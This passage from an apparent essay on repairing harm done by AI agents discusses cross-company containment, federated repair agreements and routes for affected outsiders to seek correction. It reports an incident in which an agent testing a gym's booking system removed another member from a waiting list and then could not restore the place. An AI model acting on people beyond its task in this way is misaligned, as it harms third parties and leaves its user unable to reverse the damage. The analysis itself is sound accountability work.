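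Neither company could have carried out the whole repair alone. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but needed OpenAI to switch them off, and OpenAI had no power to replace Hugging Face's credentials. JFrog had to fix the flaws in its package server software, and Hugging Face advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution. These organisations cooperated, and their interests largely coincided. A competitor, or an owner nobody can identify, might not respond.

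A federated agreement could settle some of this in advance. Its members might promise, for example, to keep earlier versions of shared records for 30 days, answer repair requests within four hours and use common reference numbers for their agents' actions. They could then measure authority as the share of affected systems that these promises cover. A high share does not guarantee repair. If nine of ten systems are covered but the tenth holds the only remaining copy of a file, the members cannot restore that file without help from the tenth system's owner.

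The people affected may belong to none of the organisations. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record while the person harmed has no notice of the action, no reference number for it and no way to have it corrected. Only one of the 63 documents they examined clearly described how anyone could challenge an agent's action. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience its own account of an action, linked to the same reference number and source record. A person outside the organisation might need to know only what the agent did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to ask for a correction.

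Even with such a route, a repair may need more than one person's consent. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The gym's staff might have been able to, but if others had moved up in the meantime, putting the member back would have meant moving them down again.
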